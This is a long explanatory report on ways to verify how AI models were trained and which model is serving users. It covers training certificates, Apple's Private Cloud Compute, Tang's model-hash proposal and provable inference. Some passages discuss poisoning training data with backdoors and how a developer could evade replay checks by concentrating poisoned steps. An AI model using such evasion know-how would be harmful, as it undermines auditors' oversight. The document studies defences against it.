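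In other experiments they swapped, added or removed training sequences. With 1% of steps replayed, the system caught nearly all attacks of the size that earlier researchers had found could poison a model. The memory test of Choi and colleagues did not reliably catch added sequences.

However, Liu and Sharma spread these attacks evenly over the training run. A developer that puts all its poisoned documents into one step still has a 99% chance of escaping detection, just as with random checks of Open-1B. One remedy is to use measurements from the run to help choose which steps to check. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by an outside company, uses such measurements to sort steps into groups and samples from each group, so that unusual steps can get more attention.

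The speed tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, on two NVIDIA H100 chips, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This slowdown is far smaller than Gensyn's fivefold one, mainly because the software replays each step on the machines that ran it and doesn't need different types of chips to produce identical results. But Liu and Sharma measured the slowdown over 100 million tokens, and Open-1B's full run used 4,000 times as many. The largest Llama 3.1 model also has about 200 times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

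### What the method takes on trust

The developer controls the computers that produce the certificate. If it could extract the signing keys from the software, it could sign a record of a training run that never happened. Liu and Sharma hide the keys and the inner workings of the program in deliberately confusing code, a technique known as *white-box cryptography*. They assume the developer can't forge, copy or modify this code.

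Liu and Sharma gave the program to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false certificate, which it had not managed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and a company facing a large lawsuit over its training data could put a team of experts on the problem for months. For the formal proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a stronger safeguard, such as a cryptographic proof that the recording software ran unmodified. To make the program faster, they left this safeguard out of the version they tested.

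The verifier also needs the starting weights. For a model trained from scratch, these are random numbers, but for a fine-tuned model they come from an earlier training run. The new certificate doesn't cover the data used in that run.

A developer could also hide data in the training program. If the program contains a copy of a book, the book never has to appear in a batch. The software therefore measures the size of the compiled program, which makes it hard to hide much data this way.

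### Zero-knowledge proofs and security chips

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust the recording software, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. One existing system needs about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights. Existing systems also replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with a kind that is easier to prove, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip did.

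Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run. In their design, the developer publishes commitments to its data, starting weights and model structure before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. An auditor then picks moments at random, and the developer proves that the committed program and data produced the results at those moments.

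So far this design is a plan with cost estimates. The plan allows about 36 months for a deployable proof of concept and lists 13 open problems. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, or models that send each token through only part of the network. Both are increasingly important for the most capable models.

Another option is to certify the training run with a security chip. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, and the startup Mithril Security. The prototype uses a *trusted platform module*, a chip found in most servers. When the server starts, the system stores hashes of its basic software in the chip. It later adds hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and the chip issues a certificate that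 links them.

Nobody has to replay the training, but the verifier has to trust the chip and the cloud provider. A list of hashes doesn't show that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could also confirm this. They acknowledge elsewhere that the project has not yet dealt with poisoned data. The prototype handles only fine-tuning on data publicly available online, and no outsider had audited it when they published.

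*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training job itself and signs hashes of the job's inputs and outputs. The platform currently supports tables and images, but not language models.

### What this leaves for closed models

How much an outsider can check with a Training Witnesses certificate depends on what the developer has released:

| What an outsider can check | Fully open model | Open-weight model | Closed model |
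|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on the data it declared | Yes | No | No |
| A given text, such as a test question, was not in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |

To link a certificate to a model, the checker computes the fingerprint of the final weights and looks for it in the certificate. Users of a closed model don't have its weights, so the developer could show them a genuine certificate for a different model. An auditor with access to the weights would help, as would a proof that each reply came from the committed model. The checker also needs the starting weights, which reveal the model's structure, and closed labs often keep that secret.

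Some researchers propose that developers deposit commitments with an outside body during training. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes this among the rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Developers would commit to every checkpoint, and to the data used along the way, by sending only signed hashes to at least one independent governing body.

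To run a check, a verifier would choose some of the developer's commitments at random. The developer would then load the matching files into an isolated computer, which would output only what the two sides had agreed on beforehand. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests a simpler version, in which a company publishes a commitment to its training data and opens it for a regulator. California's training-data law and the EU's AI Act require only summaries of the data.

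A deposit would stop a developer from changing its account after a lawsuit or an accident, but not from depositing a false one. Cankaya and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore also want evidence that the developer doesn't control. They would attach devices to the cables between a data center's computers to hash the traffic, and a false account of training would have to match those hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

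Methods that rely on training records don't help with closed models that developers have already trained without them. Outsiders can only look for traces of a text in the model's replies. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the usual statistical tests cannot prove that a model was trained on a text. Measuring how often such a test gives a false alarm would require a version of the model trained without the text, which nobody outside the company can make. Zhang and colleagues consider other evidence sound, such as getting the model to reproduce the text, or finding that it has learned a random string that the writer planted in the text before publishing it.

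### Reworded copies

Even a complete and honest record of the training data can miss reworded text, because rewording changes the hashes. If the certificate uses windows of 50 tokens, changing every fiftieth token alters every window, so a novelist who searches for her book would find nothing. Her search would also miss a translation or a close paraphrase. Similarly, a certificate can show that an exact test question was not in the training data, but the model may still have trained on a version with different names and numbers.

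Exact matching can also wrongly suggest that a document is in the data. A passage from the novel may be there only because a reviewer quoted it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's ability to tell if a document is in a dataset depends on how long and distinctive the document is, since "overlap itself is a fuzzy concept". Longer windows produce fewer accidental matches but miss more copies with small changes.

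Finding paraphrases requires access to the data itself. An auditor could search it for the novel's characters and plot, and use the hashes in the certificate to check that the developer handed over the same data it recorded during training.

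## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: publishing hashes of the software that runs

Even a perfect record of a model's training doesn't show what is running on the developer's servers today. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers, the user's device checks part of what they are running before it sends them anything. PCC handles the harder tasks from Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, while a small model on the device handles the easy ones. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that PCC serves hundreds of millions of people.

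Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to protect privacy, not to identify models. A server has to decrypt an email to summarize it, and with most cloud services the user must then trust the company not to keep a copy. Apple's June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets a stricter goal. The servers should run software that can't keep a copy, and outsiders should be able to confirm that they do.

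### Following one request

Suppose someone asks their phone to summarize an email. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's features, summarizing used PCC and proofreading did not. The device makes this choice in the background, and users can't restrict it to the local model. For the summary, the following happens:

1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
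2. Apple's system offers a small group of servers. Each one supplies a signed report containing hashes of its software and a public key for encrypting messages to it.
3. The phone checks that Apple has certified the hardware, and looks for the hashes in a public transparency log.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the email so that only those servers can read it. If no server passes, the phone doesn't send the email.
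5. A server decrypts the email, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the user's data.

The key has to belong to the machine in the report. Otherwise a dishonest server could show the phone a good report from another machine and have the phone encrypt the email with the server's own key. The secret half of the key is in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips designed to prevent anyone from copying that half.

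The phone also has to show that it is allowed to use the service without revealing whose it is. It does this with tokens that Apple signs without seeing them. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, compares them to arcade coins, which a machine accepts without identifying the buyer.

The hashes are useful because the privacy protections are mostly in the software. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so even its administrators have no ordinary way to see a request. Researchers can inspect the software for such features, and the hash can be used to check that the machine receiving a request runs the software they inspected.

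### What Apple publishes, and what it keeps

The phone accepts any software in the log, and Apple decides what goes in. But if Apple released a version that copied emails, the log would contain a permanent record of it.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out. Until then, phones may send users' emails to be processed by software that no outsider has inspected. Anthropic's hashes of software flaws are a similar commitment with a deadline.

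According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) and the original announcement, researchers get:

- the compiled software of every production release, including the operating system
- the source code of some security-critical parts, under a license that limits its use
- a research environment that runs the server software on a Mac, with small changes and with demonstration models
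- rewards for finding flaws, including up to $100,000 for running code that the report doesn't cover and up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that takes control of a server

Apple withholds the rest of the source code, and its builds are not reproducible. Researchers therefore can't rebuild the software and compare hashes, as Debian's users can. They have to reverse-engineer the compiled programs, and Dittmar and colleagues note that these programs lack the labels that would make this easier.

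### Does the log cover the model?

Apple's announcement promises to log "the measurements of all code running on PCC". Model weights are data rather than code, but Apple separately says that "all code and model assets" have the same protection against tampering, so a server should detect if someone alters the weights after Apple has approved them. However, the announcement doesn't promise a public hash of the weights, and its list of software for inspection includes the operating system, applications and other programs, but not the model.

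Apple also has a longer Security Guide, whose headings appear on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. One heading covers settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a server behaves between restarts. It doesn't specify whether these include weights, or whether the log covers them. Another describes retrieving data from servers outside PCC's protected area, so some of the information used in a reply may come from machines that the phone never checked.

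The announcement does not cover training data. Dittmar and colleagues point to a 2024 technical report in which Apple described how it trained its models, but outsiders cannot use PCC to check that description. The novelist could not use the log to find out whether her books were in the training data.

### What outside researchers found

Early reactions to Apple's design were favorable. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, called the design "exceptional" within days of the announcement, before anyone could test the service.

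Dittmar and colleagues tested it two years later. Apple writes the phone software that checks the servers as well as the server software, so they first took apart the programs on a Mac and an iPhone. These did use the PCC protocol. The researchers then altered the tokens stored on their devices and watched how the servers responded:

- They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times.
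- Apple's documentation says that the servers check that each one-time token came from the same device's longer-lived token. Requests still worked when the researchers mixed tokens from two Macs.
- Apple's published source code checks the signature on the longer-lived token. The servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out.

None of these tests exposed anyone's email. They mainly concern Apple's control over who uses the service. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

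The missing signature check matters most for reproducibility. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists in the software but is not switched on. If so, a reproducible build would have confirmed that the source code was genuine without revealing that the check was off. A researcher needs a server's settings as well as its code to predict what the server does.

The researchers also wanted to know which model they were using. PCC has no interface for outside programmers, so they turned off some of a Mac's security features and built a chatbot that could send PCC any question. They gave the model a standard multiple-choice test with five worked examples first, as Apple had done in 2024, and it did noticeably worse than Apple had reported. They suspect that differences in setup explain most of the gap, but could not rule out that Apple had tested a slightly different model from the one it serves.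 If Apple had published a hash of the weights it tested, and its servers reported a hash of the weights they run, anyone could have checked whether the two matched.

The researchers' tests ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, and Apple and Google announced a new model in January. To check whether Apple had switched models partway through, the researchers repeated some of their questions and got the same answers. This is reasonable evidence that the model hadn't changed, but they needed it even though the service has a public log of its software.

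### Google's technology, and Google's servers

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the new models, which arrived in June 2026, as Apple's own, built with "the technologies behind" Google's Gemini. This wording leaves open whether Apple adapted Gemini's weights or used Google's methods to train new ones. In July 2025, Dittmar and colleagues compared Apple's model at the time with Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek on 31 moral dilemmas. The four models disagreed on 14 of them, which the researchers took as evidence that Apple had trained its own model. But fine-tuning can also change such answers, and the comparison predates the new models.

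A hash of the new weights also wouldn't show whether the model was adapted from Gemini or trained from scratch, because it would differ from Gemini's hash in both cases.

Apple also began running its most demanding tasks outside its own servers, on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. Apple still controls the PCC software there, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple promised to publish all the compiled programs, as before, and to give some researchers access to live servers. Some protections were missing at first, and Apple planned to add them during a preview over the summer.

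For Google's side of the arrangement, Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath PCC on each machine (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Outsiders can read this software's source code, which they cannot do for most of PCC.

### How Google's and Meta's own services compare

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones and other devices. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes hashes of the application programs before they start handling requests. Neither this document nor Apple's announcement includes a promise to publish hashes of the weights.

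Apple's and Google's systems differ mainly in who checks the servers. An iPhone itself compares a server's report with the public log. In Google's system, each server reports to an internal Google service called Borg Prime, which decides whether the server may use a secret key. The phone checks only that the server can use the key, and relies on Google to have compared the software with the right hashes.

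Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports several flaws. One might let an attacker identify users from the timing of their requests, although the reviewers thought it would be hard to exploit. They concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. For example, Google could make Borg Prime approve a modified server that sends copies of users' data elsewhere.

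Even a paid auditor with Google's cooperation couldn't check everything. The reviewers didn't have permission to check for themselves whether a crashing program would save users' data to a file, so Google's staff crashed the programs and showed them the result over a shared screen. The review also excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that protects many of the servers.

| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute |
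|---|---|---|
| What the public hashes cover | All code on the servers | Application programs |
| Who publishes the log | Apple | Google |
| Who compares a server with the approved hashes | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone, within 90 days | Auditors, with wider access planned as of November 2025 |
| Outside reviews | Trail of Bits (design), Dittmar and colleagues (devices and live service) | Anderson and colleagues, paid by Google |

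In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, a service for WhatsApp. Sending messages to an ordinary AI server would break WhatsApp's promise that nobody else can read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta's claim that "not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read what the service processes. Mortensen considers Meta's approach essentially the same as Apple's, but he compares only general principles, not whether Meta measures the weights, who keeps its log or who has audited it.

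### Trusting the company that built the machine

All these services depend on hardware to report accurately what software is running. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar system for widely available chips, objects that in Apple's original design "the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party". Apple makes the chip, certifies it, writes the software and runs the service. If Apple generated the chips' secret keys carelessly, or kept copies, it could produce valid reports for software that wasn't running. Mortensen gives similar examples, though he doesn't suggest that Apple has done any of this.

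Using another company's chips shifts trust to that company. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of widely used processors. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, describes a record of vulnerabilities that "grows every year". The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises users to adopt the technology only if the expected security benefits exceed the costs, and to account for the remaining risks.

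Apple tries to make attacks on the hardware expensive and hard to aim at one person. Before sealing each server, it photographs the components in high resolution, and an outside observer monitors later checks in the data center. The phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, and the system that picks them doesn't receive the user's identity. Someone who broke into a single server would see only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

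For the servers in Google's data centers, Apple added a tamper-evident ledger of every machine to guard against swapped hardware. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the software report also depends on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so an attacker would have to defeat both companies' hardware or get both to cooperate. This partly answers the objection in *OpenPcc*, since Apple no longer makes the chips that attest to its software.

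Anderson and colleagues argue that some trust in the builder is unavoidable for now. The chips must work on unencrypted data, so whoever designs them could add a hidden way to copy it. Existing methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware and hide the model from the user, but the server can still see the user's email.

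### Using the same machinery to identify a model

A request to PCC specifies a model by name. For example, the chatbot built by Dittmar and colleagues requested "instruct_server_v1.base". But Apple could serve different weights under that name. To identify the model, the server's report would also need to include a hash of the loaded weights, and the phone would need to check that the hash is in the log.

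Tinfoil, which hosts AI models on protected servers, already includes the weights in its checks. Its *Attestation architecture* describes a service on each machine that verifies the weights, which are stored on a read-only disk. With an open-weight model, a customer could compare the verified hash with that of a downloaded copy. This would address the problem of hosting companies that advertise one model and serve another.

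The report would have to cover more than the weights, since a new system prompt or filter can also change the replies. In Google's service, for example, a separate group of servers filters each answer before the user sees it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns that some systems measure only a machine's basic image and not the applications inside it, so two servers can send identical reports while running different programs. Users would also need signed replies, as in Sharif's proposal, to prove later which model wrote a reply.

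Closed labs have their own reason to build such servers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a lab can make its weights harder to steal by encrypting them so that only approved servers can decrypt them. It puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. Adding a hash of the weights to the servers' reports would then be a fairly small technical step, though the lab would have to agree to reveal every time it changed the model.

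Users of a closed model could then check that today's model is the same as yesterday's, so they would know if the company had replaced it, even if the name stayed the same. They could also check that it is the model an auditor examined, which is why some proposals combine the hash with safety tests run on attested hardware.

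## Audrey Tang's proposal: an identity hash for every closed model

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and now its cyber ambassador, made one such proposal in August 2026. It starts from how labs release closed models. A lab may first write a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a developer's explanation of why it thinks its system is safe enough. The lab then publishes the results of its safety tests in a *system card*.

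Outsiders can't confirm that customers get the model the lab tested, or that the lab kept a complete record of the tests. The lab may also sell two different systems under one name. If it changes the weights or a filter, "Model 4.5" can behave differently from one day to the next, and the system card may describe neither version. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) had already pointed out that people harmed by an AI system may lack the information they need to seek redress, and suggested giving systems identifiers.

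Tang compares this with commercial operating systems, where, Tang says, reproducible builds and a hash for every component are the norm. That overstates current practice, since Apple's builds are not reproducible even for Private Cloud Compute, and Debian, which is free software, began blocking unreproducible packages only in May 2026. But Tang is right that a buyer of ordinary software can at least hash the files.

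### Who could check what, and when

The proposal has three steps, plus zero-knowledge proofs as a later improvement:

| Step | Who could check | What they could check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a hash in the model's ID and make outputs replayable | Customers | Whether the ID has changed, and whether an old prompt still gets the same reply | At any time |
| | Auditors who have the weights | Whether a reply came from the model with that hash | At any time |
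| Record the safety tests in a trusted execution environment | Anyone who receives the signed record | Whether anyone edited it, and which model the lab tested | From the model's release |
| Hold the exact model in escrow and reveal it later | Anyone with enough computing power | Whether the hash and the test transcripts are genuine | After the reveal |
| Issue zero-knowledge proofs | Anyone who receives a proof | Whether the committed model produced a particular output | Before the reveal |

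The first step is the weakest on its own, because a server can print any hash and only someone with the weights can connect a reply to it. A customer could save some replies and send the same prompts again a month later. A different reply under the same ID would suggest that something had changed, but identical replies would prove less, since the operator could have stored the old ones.

In the second step, the hardware would sign the complete transcripts of the tests, hashes of the inputs and a report of the software it had loaded. The lab could then no longer remove an embarrassing answer from the record. It could still run the tests ten times and publish the best record, unless it had to register every attempt in advance, as Liu and Sharma require for training runs. The record would also be only as trustworthy as the chip, and Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring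 in AI Governance*, finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable for this kind of use.

The third step sets a date for opening the commitment, since commercial model weights otherwise have none. The lab would place a copy of the deployed system in *escrow*, leaving it with someone who must release it under agreed conditions. For example, Tang suggests releasing it once public models have overtaken it on every risk that people track. Publishing the old model should then add little danger, and anyone could hash it and rerun the safety tests.

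A lab that tested one model and sold another would be found out late, perhaps years after customers stopped using either. Expecting to be found out would still give the lab a reason to be honest. But someone has to decide when the condition is met, and the lab will often have a commercial reason to argue that it hasn't been.

### The code that X published

Tang's proposal came out of work on X (formerly Twitter). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had invited Tang to help it release the program behind "For You", the platform's default feed.

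X had published code before, in 2023, but Messing described that release as "highly redacted" and incomplete in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. Musk promised to keep the code up to date, but Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that he never did. According to PPC Land, X released the code of a redesigned system in January 2026 that replaced the hand-written ranking rules with a model based on SpaceXAI's Grok.

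In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions". He also said X would invite outside reviewers to examine the running system and confirm that it uses the published code. Ten days later, X had not named any reviewers or explained how they would work, according to *马斯克推动X全面开源* (IT之家, 2026).

The next release came on August 13. It included the ranking code, the filters and the importance given to different signals, and made the published codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today reported that X also began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels its systems have put on their posts.

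Clayton Bax read the code the next day and described it in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. Some of what Bax found was not in X's announcement. For example, the check for coordinated spam in replies doesn't run if the person who started the thread has fewer than 1,000 followers, and it skips replies from accounts with the grey badge that X gives to governments. Bax also found that X had left out important parts:

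- The instructions for the language model that looks for this spam are missing. A note in the code explains that X withheld them to make the system harder to game.
- X published a small demonstration version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes in size. The documentation states that the version on X's servers is larger, but not how much larger.

The missing ranking model matters more, because it largely decides which posts people see. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research said that older versions of the code had directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. If the new model has learned a similar preference, that preference will be in the weights and won't be visible in the code.

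According to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, some researchers saw the code before its release, but seeing the code is different from inspecting X's servers. Bax concluded that nobody outside X can match the release to the running system without the weights X uses. Tang argues that publishing those weights would still not identify the system and could help fraudsters.

Under Tang's plan, X could publish a combined hash of the code, the hidden instructions and the ranking model, and put the withheld parts in escrow. Replaying one person's feed would still be difficult, because the feed depends on what that person has done on X and which posts were available at the time. X would have to record all of that too.

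### Why the same prompt gets different answers

In an earlier remark, Tang wished for signed models that answer a question the same way every time "instead of rolling a die". Some of this randomness is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the server always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply.

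In practice, a model often gives different replies to the same prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of SGLang, a free program for running language models. In SGLang's normal mode, one prompt got 18 different replies in 50 tries.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences between a model's answers to the same prompt to how busy the server is, as Willison (2025) highlighted. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch keeps changing. The lab also shows that a common explanation, that the parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, can't be the main cause, because a chip that repeats the same large multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

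Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain the effect with a chip that has two processors and must add up four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request:

- If there is only one request, the processors share the work. One computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the chip adds the two results.
- If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right.

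Because of rounding, the two methods can give slightly different totals, just as they can in training. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model outputs. The model then continues from a different token, so the rest of the reply may also differ.

*Batch-invariant* code prevents this by splitting each sum the same way regardless of batch size. LMSYS added such code to SGLang, and every prompt in its tests then got the same reply in all 50 tries. LMSYS also added a way to make the random draws repeatable, so the method works at higher temperatures too.

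### What repeatable answers cost

The drawback is speed. A split that keeps the whole chip busy with one request creates extra work when there are many, and a single fixed method can't suit both cases. Reports of the cost vary a great deal:

- LMSYS puts the slowdown at 61.5% for Thinking Machines' 2025 version and at 34.35% on average for its own.
- Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives a figure of about 20% for Thinking Machines, measured as lost *throughput*, the amount of text a server produces per second.
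- In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests. When just one of them needed a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported "minimal" overhead for its V4 model, according to Cankaya.
- Zhao and colleagues measured losses in throughput of up to 74%.

The two figures for Thinking Machines don't agree even after conversion. A job that takes 61.5% longer has a throughput about 38% lower, so they probably come from different measurements. The slowdown depends on the model, the workload and how much effort engineers put into the code. LMSYS blamed most of its slowdown on unoptimized code. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (jianyuh, 2026) describes a pair of programs that DeepSeek built for one demanding part of the calculation. A large lab could perhaps do as well, but DeepSeek's description of its own overhead is weak evidence for that.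 In 2025 LMSYS still recommended its repeatable mode mainly for debugging.

Zhao and colleagues found a faster way to get identical replies. Most standard code gives a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a fixed size while generating the replies. In one test with 32 requests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary code, 88.4 with batch-invariant code and 32.6 with CoRun. They promise identical replies only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format.

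An auditor may not need special code to reproduce a model's reply. Cankaya ran ordinary software on several kinds of NVIDIA chip and got identical results whenever the chip model, software, number format and batch size were the same. The only exceptions were some models with quantized weights, and Cankaya traced the differences to code that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. For all other models, the operator only needs to log the batch size at each step so that an auditor with the weights can recreate the same conditions and reproduce the reply exactly.

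The auditor wouldn't have to read other people's messages either. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in a batch could change a reply, but their content never did.

This doesn't help customers, who don't have the weights and can't choose the batch size on someone else's server. They can check a model by asking the same question twice only if the operator uses batch-invariant code or a system like CoRun. A lab could reasonably start with logs for auditors, which cost almost nothing, and offer repeatable answers to customers willing to pay for the slower service.

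With escrow, the original chips may be hard to find by the time of the reveal. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips, including their rounding, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. A similar program could let people rerun old safety tests long after the hardware is gone, though probably only a small sample of them.

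Customers of a service like Tinfoil, whose servers verify the weights they load, can identify a model without exact replay, even if its replies vary. Replay is useful to people who don't trust the hardware.

### Objections to the plan

A hash of the weights would not cover the rest of the deployed system, so the lab could also hash the system prompt, filters, routing rules and settings. It could list all the hashes in a manifest, as publishers of signed open models do, and put the manifest's own hash in the model's ID. Customers who saw the list could tell which part had changed. System prompts can be short enough to guess, so the lab should add a secret random number to them before hashing. The lab can't hash in advance the web pages that a chatbot looks up during a conversation, so it would have to record those with each reply.

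A lab may also run the same model in several quantized forms, each with a different hash. For this purpose, it should treat them as different models. Cankaya found that number format affected results more than chip type or batch size did, and safety test results for one version may not hold for another. The lab could list every approved hash under the model's name and sign a record linking each quantized version to the original, as Sharif suggests. Customers would then find out when they were getting the cheaper version.

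A lab that changed something every day would also publish 365 hashes a year, but software can compare them automatically, as iPhones already do for Apple's servers. The lab could not repeat its full safety tests every day, so most of its snapshots would have no tests of their own. That is already true of any lab that updates its system without retesting it. The version labels some labs offer don't reveal how often this happens, because customers have to trust the lab to change the label whenever it changes the system. With hashes, everyone could see how many changes had followed the last test.

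The risk of theft is harder to answer. The weights of a leading model would be valuable to competitors, criminals and foreign governments, and an escrow copy gives them another copy to steal. The lab could encrypt it and divide the key among several organizations, so that a thief would need to break into more than one. But an escrow agent who can't open the file also can't check that it contains the right model. Somebody would have to hash the weights and watch them being encrypted, or rely on trusted hardware to do both.

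A simpler option is to leave the weights with the lab, which has to protect them anyway, and deposit only the hash. A court or an auditor could still demand the file and compare it with the hash. But the lab might delete the model or refuse to publish it when publication was due. For the most dangerous models, that may be a risk worth taking, because a stolen or published model can't be taken back.

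Revealing the weights on schedule could still do harm that Tang's condition doesn't cover. The weights may contain personal information that the model memorized, or design secrets that the lab still uses in newer models. Letting an auditor examine the model in private would avoid most of this harm, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

### Putting the hashes in a government registry

Few labs are likely to do all this voluntarily. Two years earlier, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on the law instead, with national governments keeping databases of the most capable models, much as they already do for medical devices, chemicals and nuclear material.

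Developers would have to register a model before deploying it and state, among other things:

- its size and, in broad terms, its design
- how much computing power they used to train it
- how much training data they used, of what type and from where
- how they protect it against theft
- the results of their tests

A government could fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply. Companies that use these models would have to verify that each one is registered. McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to keep sensitive information confidential, and they did not want it to set safety standards or require a license.

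Such a registry would have legal force, which Tang's plan lacks, but it would identify models much less precisely. Developers would have to review their entries only twice a year, and they could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. The proposal's summary doesn't list a hash among the required information. A bank could therefore confirm that "Model 4.5" was registered, but not whether the model answering its customers was the one in the entry.

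Adding hashes to registry entries would fix much of this. McKernon and colleagues mention that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of medical devices with a unique identifier, model and version for each. A registry entry could similarly list a model's current hashes, and the developer would add a new one before each update. The bank's software could then compare the hash the server's hardware reports with the list. The registry would not need to hold any weights, so a break-in would not expose them.

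A government registry would also give each hash an official date. Tang's plan depends on that date, because a lab that can backdate a hash can wait to see how a model behaves and then choose which version to say it tested.

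## FlashProve: proving that a reply came from a committed model

Tang's plan left zero-knowledge proofs for later. Such a proof would let a customer check which model wrote a reply without waiting for the lab to reveal the weights, but producing one for a large language model took far too much computation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces these proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

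Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what users can't rule out today. A routing service, which passes requests on to other companies' models, may secretly substitute a cheaper one. An attacker may have changed the reply before it reached the user.

### From commitment to proof

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from two universities, EPFL and MIT, and from StarkWare, a cryptography company. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. The process has four steps, with figures from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

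1. The provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Customers download the commitment, about 6.5 MB, once.
2. A customer sends a prompt and gets a reply in the usual way.
3. The provider runs the finished text through FlashProve. One NVIDIA H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second, and the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment. This takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. It needs no GPU, and the customer never receives the weights.

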